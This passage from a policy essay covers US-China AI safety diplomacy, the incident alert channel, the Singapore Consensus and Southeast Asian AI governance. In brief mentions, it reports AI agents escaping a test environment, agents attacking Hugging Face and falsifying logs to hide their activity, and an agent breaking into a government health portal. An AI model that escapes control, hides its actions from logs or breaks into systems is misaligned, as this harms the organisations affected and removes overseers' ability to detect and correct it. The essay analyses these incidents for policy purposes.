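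Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts and companies were still mainly focused on chip restrictions, registration, content rules and copyright.

More capable AI models and incidents probably explain when Chinese officials took up loss of control, and would have pushed them towards it without any outreach. Local organisations and scientists more likely influenced the details. When an agent broke out of its test environment, Chinese standards drafters already had a term for the problem, a list of related dangers and colleagues who had tested for them. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had put much of this material into Chinese a year earlier. Finding out whether the drafters used it would require the successive drafts of the framework and the comments on them, which TC260 has not published.

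## From unofficial to official talks between the United States and China

Chinese regulators can order companies in China to control their AI agents, but making an American company tell them that its agents have broken into a Chinese network would take an agreement between the two governments. American and Chinese experts spent years discussing AI in private before their governments agreed on anything about it.

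### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side, and Fu Ying, who later presented CnAISDA to foreigners, led the Chinese side. The participants included former officials, arms control specialists and some technical experts.

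The group concentrated on weapons. Allen and Fu wrote in 2020 that it had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, how closely people should supervise such weapons, and how the two countries could agree on common norms. Participants later compiled a glossary of AI terms in both languages. The glossary addresses a real danger of misunderstanding, even if it seems a modest result for years of meetings. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, American and Chinese officials could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and then find that they had promised different things.

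Supporters of the dialogue say it helped prepare for the official 2024 meeting in Geneva. This claim is hard to check, because the group's early proposals were broad and many other people wanted humans to supervise AI weapons.

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials from the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China. American officials were therefore able to meet the agencies that write China's AI rules, which few foreigners get to do.

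After the meeting, American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and they held no second round while Biden was president.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their written accounts of the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares it with what the two countries said about military AI in 2026.

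Neither government gave up much by making the commitment, because neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in such decisions, so only China's agreement was new. The presidents did not say how either country could check that the other was keeping its word, which would be very hard without seeing inside the other's nuclear command system.

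### New talks under Trump

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The talks began on 20 September in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were meeting about trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published in China Daily, covers AI in a single sentence at the end.

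A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva, but the change of setting matters because Bessent and He have far more influence with their presidents than the officials who went there. However, they also have tariffs and rare earths to discuss, and neither is an AI specialist.

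Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing accepted later that week, when Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

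### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also told reporters that day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

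The Chinese account was more cautious. According to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

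| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet in November |
| Alerts (September) | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | No major military operation without a human involved, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control |
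| Next step (November) | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

The September accounts match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology, so officials had probably negotiated a common text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" in its own version.

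The November accounts differ in substance. Xi's demand for human control covers all AI, but is so general that almost any government could accept it. Bessent's account is more specific, but he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". If humans must decide only whether to launch a major operation, a commander could approve it and leave a drone to choose whom to kill. Both armies might have to change how they use AI to find targets and intercept missiles if humans must make every military decision.

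Bessent had a reason to make the trip sound productive, since he had helped prepare it and called the understanding one of its major achievements. His account could still be true. Chinese officials may have preferred to leave a remark by Xi out of the record, or Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as one about military AI. A joint text would settle the question, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

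### Did the November dialogue take place?

The presidents' meeting was separate from the regular dialogue that they had promised to hold in November. Bessent had set out his aims for the new talks in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. The presidents could hardly have done that in an hour when they also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran.

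On 21 November, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and that preparations were under way in the trade consultation mechanism. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article from 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

No known public report confirms that the delegations met on the 27th, and neither government is known to have announced any result. The delegations may have met in private, or postponed the meeting without saying so. Until either government publishes something, the November dialogue counts as a planned meeting. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could report any progress.

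### What the alert channel lacks

Suppose AI agents run by an American company break into a Chinese hospital's network. For the channel to help, the company first has to notice the break-in, which may take a while because agents can hide what they do. In the July attack on Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. The company then has to tell the American government, where somebody has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report to China. An official has to reach a Chinese counterpart who understands the technical details. Finally, the Chinese government has to believe that the United States did not order the attack.

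The governments have not publicly settled any of these steps. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. With a wider definition, the two sides will have to use the channel more often and reveal more about their companies. A narrow definition might leave out the early signs of a more serious incident.

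The experts VOA interviewed suggested different places to draw the line. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

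Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, pointed out that before either government can tell the other about serious AI incidents, it needs rules at home that make companies report them. Each government would probably also need technical staff for the channel, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. China may be closer to having such rules because it already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but a company might not recognise every failure of an AI agent as a cybersecurity incident.

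Chinese negotiators seem to know about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone close to the Chinese negotiating team and published a possible agenda for November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted it. The agenda began with common definitions of serious risk and serious loss of control. It then covered which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information they should share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The source said there had been too little time in September to deal with specifics.

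A penalty for failing to report would be particularly hard to agree on. A country that missed a deadline might have hidden the incident, or the company might not have told the government about it. The other side would have to judge which had happened, probably during a crisis and with little evidence.

It's also unclear how the channel would work alongside the armed forces' own crisis arrangements. A government that finds foreign agents in its power grid may suspect a military attack before anyone at a finance ministry hears of it. The two militaries held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Each side would need to decide beforehand who calls whom, or two of its ministries could give the other country different explanations.

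The incident channel ranks at most as a new institution on the scale of results, and so far it is mainly official wording. There is no public evidence that either side has used it.

### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began well before the Geneva meeting and could plausibly have influenced it. Fu Ying was in a good position to tell her former colleagues at the foreign ministry, who led the Chinese delegation, what questions the Americans would raise. But Biden and Xi themselves decided to hold the Geneva talks, a year after ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject in both capitals. No public briefing paper or official's testimony links the dialogue to that decision.

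The commitment on nuclear weapons comes closest to something the group had discussed. Human supervision was one of Allen and Fu's subjects in 2020, four years before Lima. However, the Pentagon had required human judgement over the use of force in autonomous weapons since 2012, and in 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a public promise about nuclear weapons. The American diplomats who then urged China to make the same promise therefore did not need a think tank to give them the idea.

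The unofficial talks are more likely to have helped on the Chinese side. Specialists who had discussed the subject with Americans for five years could explain to their superiors what the promise meant and how little China would give up by making it. This would resemble the part China's arms control specialists played before it signed the nuclear test ban. The final text would not show this kind of influence, so anyone could easily claim it and the claim would be hard to disprove.

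A version of the incident channel also came up first in unofficial talks. The scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice called for international agreements to prepare for AI emergencies two years before the Washington summit. But governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and some people quickly likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Bessent or his staff could have copied that model without reading the scientists' statement.

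Recent incidents explain the channel better, because they show why two governments might need to tell each other that a break-in was an accident. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. When Bessent described the planned hotline in September, he connected it with risks such as agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

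The presidents decided to talk in May, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July, so the incidents don't explain that decision. Their own interests probably do. Trump and Xi had planned several meetings for 2026, and each needed something to announce. A dialogue on AI risk was easy to agree to because it committed neither side to a rule. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve such talks. Xi also gained because the American president was treating China as the only other AI power that mattered.

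By November Trump had another possible reason to support guardrails. KJZZ's report links his announcement of joint guardrails to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Two months earlier he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and nobody has shown that a private dialogue changed his mind.

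Unofficial experts may have more influence over what the two sides discuss next. While preparing its agenda for November, Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to a central participant in the Track 2 talks and to private organisations that work between the two countries. American participants had met Chinese agencies in Beijing in August, a few weeks before Bessent made his proposal. These contacts are consistent with experts having helped to shape the talks, but officials could have decided what they wanted before consulting them.

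Without the unofficial dialogues, the two governments would probably still have met in Geneva and set up an incident channel in 2026. They might have taken longer to settle the wording, particularly on nuclear weapons.

### The suspicion that safety means staying behind

Chinese officials have practical reasons to distrust American proposals on AI safety. If American companies are a year ahead and both countries slow down equally, the Americans stay a year ahead for as long as the slowdown lasts. Meanwhile, Washington can keep restricting the chips China needs to catch up. The nuclear test ban put China in a similar position.

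In September 2026, heads of American AI companies called for slower frontier development and for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards. China's foreign ministry rejected the calls to slow down, warned against "spreading panic", and said all parties should work together to keep AI open, inclusive and beneficial to humanity. Guancha reported the ministry's response in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), an article based on Axios.

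The foreign ministry's reply did not rule out cooperation on safety, and He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent that same week. The Trump administration had itself refused to slow American companies down. Both governments wanted to reduce some risks while continuing to compete. This is a serious problem for advocates of a slowdown, because neither government can argue at home that the other is willing to stop.

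Chinese diplomats prefer to talk about cooperation and about restrictions they consider unfair. Foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should have more dialogue on AI, and he opposed turning technology into a matter of security or politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). A few days earlier, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, had called it foolish to approach such an advanced field with fear, suspicion and hostility. He too wanted both countries to stop stretching the idea of national security, according to HK01's *中美AI博弈* (2026).

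An American who opens a meeting by raising the risks of bioweapons and runaway agents may therefore get a reply about chips and visas. Wang and Cui have an obvious interest in getting restrictions lifted, so their complaints don't prove that they believe the warnings are a trick. But even a Chinese official who sincerely worries about loss of control has to explain to colleagues why the country restricting China's access to chips should help set China's safety rules.

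### What Washington fears giving away

American officials worry that safety talks could help China catch up. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, carries that risk. To show Chinese engineers how a test detects that a model can break into a power station, American engineers might have to describe the attack that worked. Discussing only how to organise a test is less risky, but it also tells the other side less about what the model can do.

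Bessent has argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to keep their lead. On this view, a stronger China is itself a safety risk. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, and Bessent's remarks largely support this conclusion.

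Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that neither country has much reason to accept limits, because the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be near the most the relationship would allow. He still saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

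Fear of espionage makes this harder. Suspicions of Chinese spying ended exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in 1999, and an engineer whom Washington asks to share test methods with China might reasonably hesitate.

### Chip controls and the rule of 16 November

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's development of powerful AI, especially for military use. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened these controls. Some Chinese companies had got around earlier rules by renting computing power in data centres abroad, where they could use chips they weren't allowed to buy. The new rule restricts the remote use of certain advanced chips and servers.

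China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule. Trump later said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, though he acknowledged that China would then make its own. Bessent said licensed Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the United States allows them to buy. He added that they had ordered few because China was building its own supply.

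Keeping chips out of the September talks probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel, but it left out the subject that Chinese officials most readily connect with AI security. China's safety framework treats export controls as a risk, while American officials see them as a safety measure, so an agreement on "AI risks" cannot easily include them.

There is little evidence that the November rule disrupted diplomacy in the short run. Xi met Trump as planned, and both governments reportedly confirmed the next AI dialogue after the rule came out. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. If China did postpone the dialogue planned for 27 November, the rule is one possible reason, but no Chinese official is known to have cited it as a reason.

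The rule also affects governments that did not take part in these talks. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to countries including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*.

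## Singapore and Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian governments want both American chips and trade with China, and most would rather not choose between the two countries. Singapore has used this position to help AI safety researchers. In April 2025 its government brought American and Chinese scientists together to agree on what safety research the world needs. The European Union had much less success in the region two years earlier, when it sent officials to promote binding AI rules.

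### How the Singapore Consensus came about

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the 2025 meeting with support from the digital ministry, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Scientists had organised the IDAIS meetings and presented their conclusions to officials. In Singapore, a government invited the scientists, which is closer to Haas's account of officials seeking expert advice.

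However, many of the scientists were the same. The eight-member planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, three of the four people who convened IDAIS, as well as Xue Lan and Max Tegmark. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April. Euronews (2025) reported that "leaders" from those countries, including the United States and China, attended along with staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

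All the contributors to the meeting took part as individuals rather than as official representatives. The list of participants includes people from several AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the US federal government or a Chinese ministry. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and state-backed research institutes.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) say the committee drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas by companies, academics and government bodies. The participants then commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the draft several times. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA. The final text was meant to contain "points of broad consensus", but it doesn't record a vote or any objections, so we can't tell how many participants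 would defend a particular line.

The text covers only technical research and divides it into three areas:

- **Assessing risk.** Researchers would develop better tests for dangerous abilities and for loss of control, make measurements more precise, and find ways for outsiders to test a model without exposing it to theft.
- **Building trustworthy systems.** Developers would specify how a system should behave, design it to behave that way, and verify that it does.
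- **Controlling systems after deployment.** Operators would monitor a system and intervene when it goes wrong. This area also covers tracking AI across society and helping society adapt to it.

Leaving out policy made agreement easier. A scientist from a Chinese state institute and an employee of an American company can both want better tests for loss of control, even if they disagree about whether a government should stop a model that fails one.

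Song and colleagues also try to answer the worry that cooperation helps a rival by comparing AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. The comparison works well for risk thresholds, because two companies can agree on how much help with a cyberattack is too much without revealing how to build a better model. It works less well for tests, which may have to include an attack that succeeds.

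Tegmark, who had helped plan the Singapore meeting and write the text, told Euronews that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. The meeting showed that experts from rival countries can agree on research topics, but the governments in Paris had been arguing about what action to take.

In January 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was still "assessing the need for a second edition" of the government's conference (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, 2026). It went ahead that May, with participants from 13 countries. This time Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, which both try to influence governments, helped IMDA run the secretariat, and one of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI.

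*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth research area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report on AI agents set out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and the Chinese state think tank CAICT. Bengio and colleagues say the main text is "not a policy document", though they hope it will inform research funding.

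### Did Singapore follow its own priorities?

Singapore's grants are the easiest place to look for an effect of the Consensus, but it can't be the reason they existed. AI Singapore, a national research programme, offered teams up to S$1.2 million each for projects combining technical work on AI with the social sciences or humanities. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) dates the announcement to 15 April 2025, eleven days before the conference. Applicants had until July to submit, so some may have used the Consensus to write their proposals.

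The government announced the larger national research plan later, in January 2026, saying it would spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 Billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026), lists "responsible AI" among four priorities for basic research but does not specify its share of the funding or mention the Consensus. Teo spoke about the plan and the Consensus on the same evening without connecting them. She explained at some length why Singapore needs AI that uses less energy and water, then named responsible AI as another challenge.

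Singapore's AI safety institute has concentrated on everyday failures. Its web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the institute's recent tests. In one, participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, and protection was inconsistent across languages. In another, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service, and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle private data.

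These tests fit the Consensus's first area and cover Southeast Asian languages, which few large developers have much reason to test. They don't cover dangerous abilities or loss of control, which are also in that area. The two institutes are also working with the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local organisation, on a tool for identifying AI agents, according to BIIA's *Southeast Asia’s AI edge lies in reading diverse risks and collective influence*.

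The closest match to the Consensus, which had called for independent audits, is a scheme to accredit private companies that test AI systems. Teo announced it at the 2026 meeting, and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that it would start in the third quarter and cover systems used in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring.

Singapore was already moving in this direction, though. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* records that Teo presented other AI safety initiatives at the Paris summit in February 2025. IMDA officials then helped write the Consensus, so the resemblance may show that they put their own plans into the text. The Consensus is also so broad that almost any AI safety research would match some part of it, which makes a match very weak evidence of influence.

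### What Singapore gains as a host

Singapore's officials have been fairly open about what they hope to gain from being trusted by both sides. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, compared AI with finance at a September 2026 forum run by a group that promotes ties between Singapore and China (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Singapore became a financial centre without a large domestic market because companies and investors from many countries felt confident operating there, and he wanted AI companies to feel the same. A reputation for taking safety seriously probably helps with that, regardless of how widely the Consensus is read.

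Hosting also lets Singapore work with both powers without joining either one's bloc. China has invited it to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads a separate coalition called Pax Silica. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no common position on either, and that Singapore was still considering the Chinese invitation. Neutrality does not always win favours. Washington's new chip licensing rule in November covered Singapore along with other countries.

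In September 2026 Singapore signed a joint call, started by Norway and Finland, for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for governments to explore an international institution that could verify compliance. Neither Washington nor Beijing had endorsed this position, and Singapore was the only Asian country to sign, according to the Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed exploring a United Nations convention on AI safeguards.

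Balakrishnan listed loss of control among the main dangers and asked for comparable tests and a quick way to report serious incidents across borders, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He also thought it was too late to call for a halt, given great-power rivalry and the money at stake. In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

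The proposals for shared incident reporting and better tests came soon after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and followed a call by Norway and Finland. The incidents explain the timing better than the discussions Singapore's officials had been having with researchers on such subjects for more than a year. Both proposals match priorities in the 2026 Consensus, and the researchers may well have helped officials decide what to ask for, but no official has publicly said so.

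### The European Union's tour

In July 2023 Reuters reported that the EU and its member states had sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, to try to get Asian governments to follow the EU in regulating AI (The Japan Times, 2023). The rules would, for example, make technology companies disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. The EU hoped its AI Act would become a global benchmark, as its data protection law had.

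Seven people close to the talks told Reuters that the response was lukewarm. Many governments preferred to "wait and see" because they feared stifling innovation, according to the version in South China Morning Post's *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark*. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines raised this fear. Several newspapers carried the story, but it was a single report that relied partly on unnamed sources, though ASEAN's next actions support it.

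In October 2023, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a confidential draft of an AI ethics and governance guide for ASEAN, which then had ten members. The draft took a business-friendly approach, which Reuters called a setback for the EU. ASEAN adopted the guide in February 2024.

The voluntary guide encourages governments to train workers and invest in research instead of imposing strict limits, and companies to take cultural differences into account, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, called it a "baseline standard" in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (2025). ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded version and a roadmap in January 2025. The guide counts as official wording on the scale of results, though it is not the wording the EU had asked for.

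### Why the campaign failed, and what industry did

The EU's campaign failed to move ASEAN towards binding rules, even though it had governments behind it. One problem was that the AI Act was still a proposal in July 2023, so European officials were asking others to copy a law that might change. An Asian government would lose very little by waiting to see the final text and how it affected European companies.

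Another problem was that strict rules could be too burdensome for some governments to oversee and for start-ups to follow, according to an expert quoted by DW. Southeast Asia includes Singapore, with its large technology sector, and much poorer countries that are still building basic digital infrastructure. A law that requires companies to assess high-risk systems achieves little if the ministry has no staff who can understand the assessments.

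The EU also had less to offer than it did with data protection. It can let personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate, which gives other governments a reason to copy European law. The proposed AI Act contained no close equivalent. Asian companies that sell AI in Europe have to follow the European rules anyway, so their governments gain little by adopting the same rules at home.

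ASEAN decides by consensus and normally leaves regulation to its members, so a binding regional law was unlikely in 2023 whatever European officials said. ASEAN's choice of a voluntary guide is therefore weak evidence that those officials argued badly.

Technology companies had a chance to influence the guide while it was unpublished and most citizens of the region could not see it. Three sources told Reuters that the draft was going to companies for comment, and Meta, IBM and Google had received it.

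It is much harder to show that the companies changed the guide. Asian governments had already given the EU a cool reception in July, before Reuters reported that companies were commenting on the draft. The draft was also already business-friendly while companies were still being asked for their views, so that round of comments was not what made it business-friendly. The companies may have lobbied earlier, and their comments are not in the public record. Someone with both the October draft and the comments could compare them with the final guide.

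Companies may not have needed to lobby hard. A minister who wants data centres and jobs can guess that strict rules might send them to a neighbouring country. This gives industry influence that advocates of binding rules have to overcome even where no company has opposed the rules.

The tour is weaker evidence of how the region would respond to a campaign on catastrophic risk. Disclosing copyrighted material has little to do with loss of control. Singapore was also among the governments that preferred to wait in 2023, but three years later it was calling for mandatory testing of frontier models.

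### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam, by contrast, made binding rules. Its National Assembly passed a law on artificial intelligence in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on those that could do more harm. The European tour was meant to produce this kind of result.

The law firm Freshfields had found some influence from the EU's AI Act in earlier proposals for AI legislation in Vietnam, Thailand and South Korea, though each also had features of its own. Vietnam may therefore have borrowed from the EU without being persuaded by visiting EU officials. Reuters did not name Vietnam among the countries the officials approached, and Vietnamese drafters could read the Act themselves. Without evidence that a meeting made a difference, copying is the simpler explanation.

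Vietnam's case also shows that the ASEAN guide did not settle whether members would regulate AI by law. Indonesia announced plans for a national AI law in December 2023, two months before ASEAN adopted the guide. An advocate who assumes that all of Southeast Asia relies on voluntary guidance could miss the ministries that are drafting laws. But a law based on the European model may deal mostly with ordinary products and services, so adopting one doesn't show that a government is worried about losing control of AI.

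### Training officials

If ministries lack people who understand AI, training officials seems a sensible first step. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, offers such training. Its pilot fellowship gives civil servants and early-career researchers 12 weeks of training in AI safety and governance, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. The organisation planned to start with the Philippines and Indonesia, and wanted participants to gain policy research skills and useful contacts.

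It also brings officials together with companies, academics and civil society. It worked with the Brookings Institution to produce *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a study of AI policy in 11 countries. Six of its roundtables contributed to the recommendations for ASEAN, according to Brookings.

Other groups offer shorter courses. In December 2025 Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international affairs, gave officials and diplomats from ASEAN countries four days of online training. Clingendael (2026) reports that the course covered civil and military AI governance, disinformation and the use of AI in diplomacy. That may be enough time for diplomats to learn to follow a negotiation, but not for regulators to learn to judge a safety test.

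Neither organisation is known to have published the number of officials it has trained, a participant survey or an independent evaluation of the results. AI Safety Asia could better assess its fellowship's effect by following its fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected for two years. If both groups went on to draft AI policy equally often, AI Safety Asia would mainly have picked people who were going to do that anyway. If the fellows did so much more often, that would be some evidence of an effect, though with a small class a few people's careers could decide the result.

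### Malaysia's safety network

ASEAN's leaders agreed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 to create an AI safety network. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had proposed it. According to Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, Malaysia's digital ministry had carried out feasibility studies and consulted the other members through a technology policy centre. The head of that centre said the network would give members a "better voice on the global stage", which suggests that prestige was part of the appeal.

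Members of the ASEAN AI Safety Network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards, but participation is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms among the reasons for creating it. ASEAN leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

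In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister said the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Free Malaysia Today, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL*, 2026). There is no known later public report that it has opened. The network may become a working institution, but so far the evidence for it is mostly official statements.

AI Safety Asia's roundtables could have contributed to the idea. Its study with Brookings probably came too late, because it appeared in August 2025 and Kao told an audience on 12 August that ASEAN was already preparing the declaration. Foreign AI safety institutes were an obvious model, and Malaysia had its own reasons to want an achievement for its year as chair.

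### China's competing offer

China offers the region technology and training as well as ideas about governance. Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, reported that Kao welcomed a new China-ASEAN AI centre at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He said ASEAN was ready to work with China under a joint digital plan, but also warned about disinformation, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack ethical reasoning. Indonesia later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

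In November 2026 Malaysia asked for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Malaysia, which proposed the ASEAN safety network, therefore also sees China as a partner in making rules. Closer cooperation might bring Chinese work on loss of control to the region, but it could equally bring China's broader idea of AI safety, which includes political control of content.

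Japan is competing for the attention of the same governments. In January 2026 it agreed to cooperate with ASEAN on AI and, separately, to develop a Khmer language model with Cambodia. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative* reported that many countries wanted AI suited to their own languages and worried about depending too much on foreign systems. A safety researcher who offers only warnings is competing with governments that can offer a language model or a data centre. Singapore's tests in regional languages come closer to what these governments want, because they show whether AI products are safe for the people who will use them.

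## South Korea and Japan: allied governments that took different paths

South Korea and Japan both founded AI safety institutes in 2024, but then passed very different laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, puts binding duties on companies. Japan's parliament passed a law with no penalties five months later. Both governments had attended the same summits and heard the same warnings, so comparing them is a good way to find out how much outreach mattered.

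### What the Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Its rules cover generative, "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and label realistic fakes. They have heavier duties for high-impact and high-performance systems.

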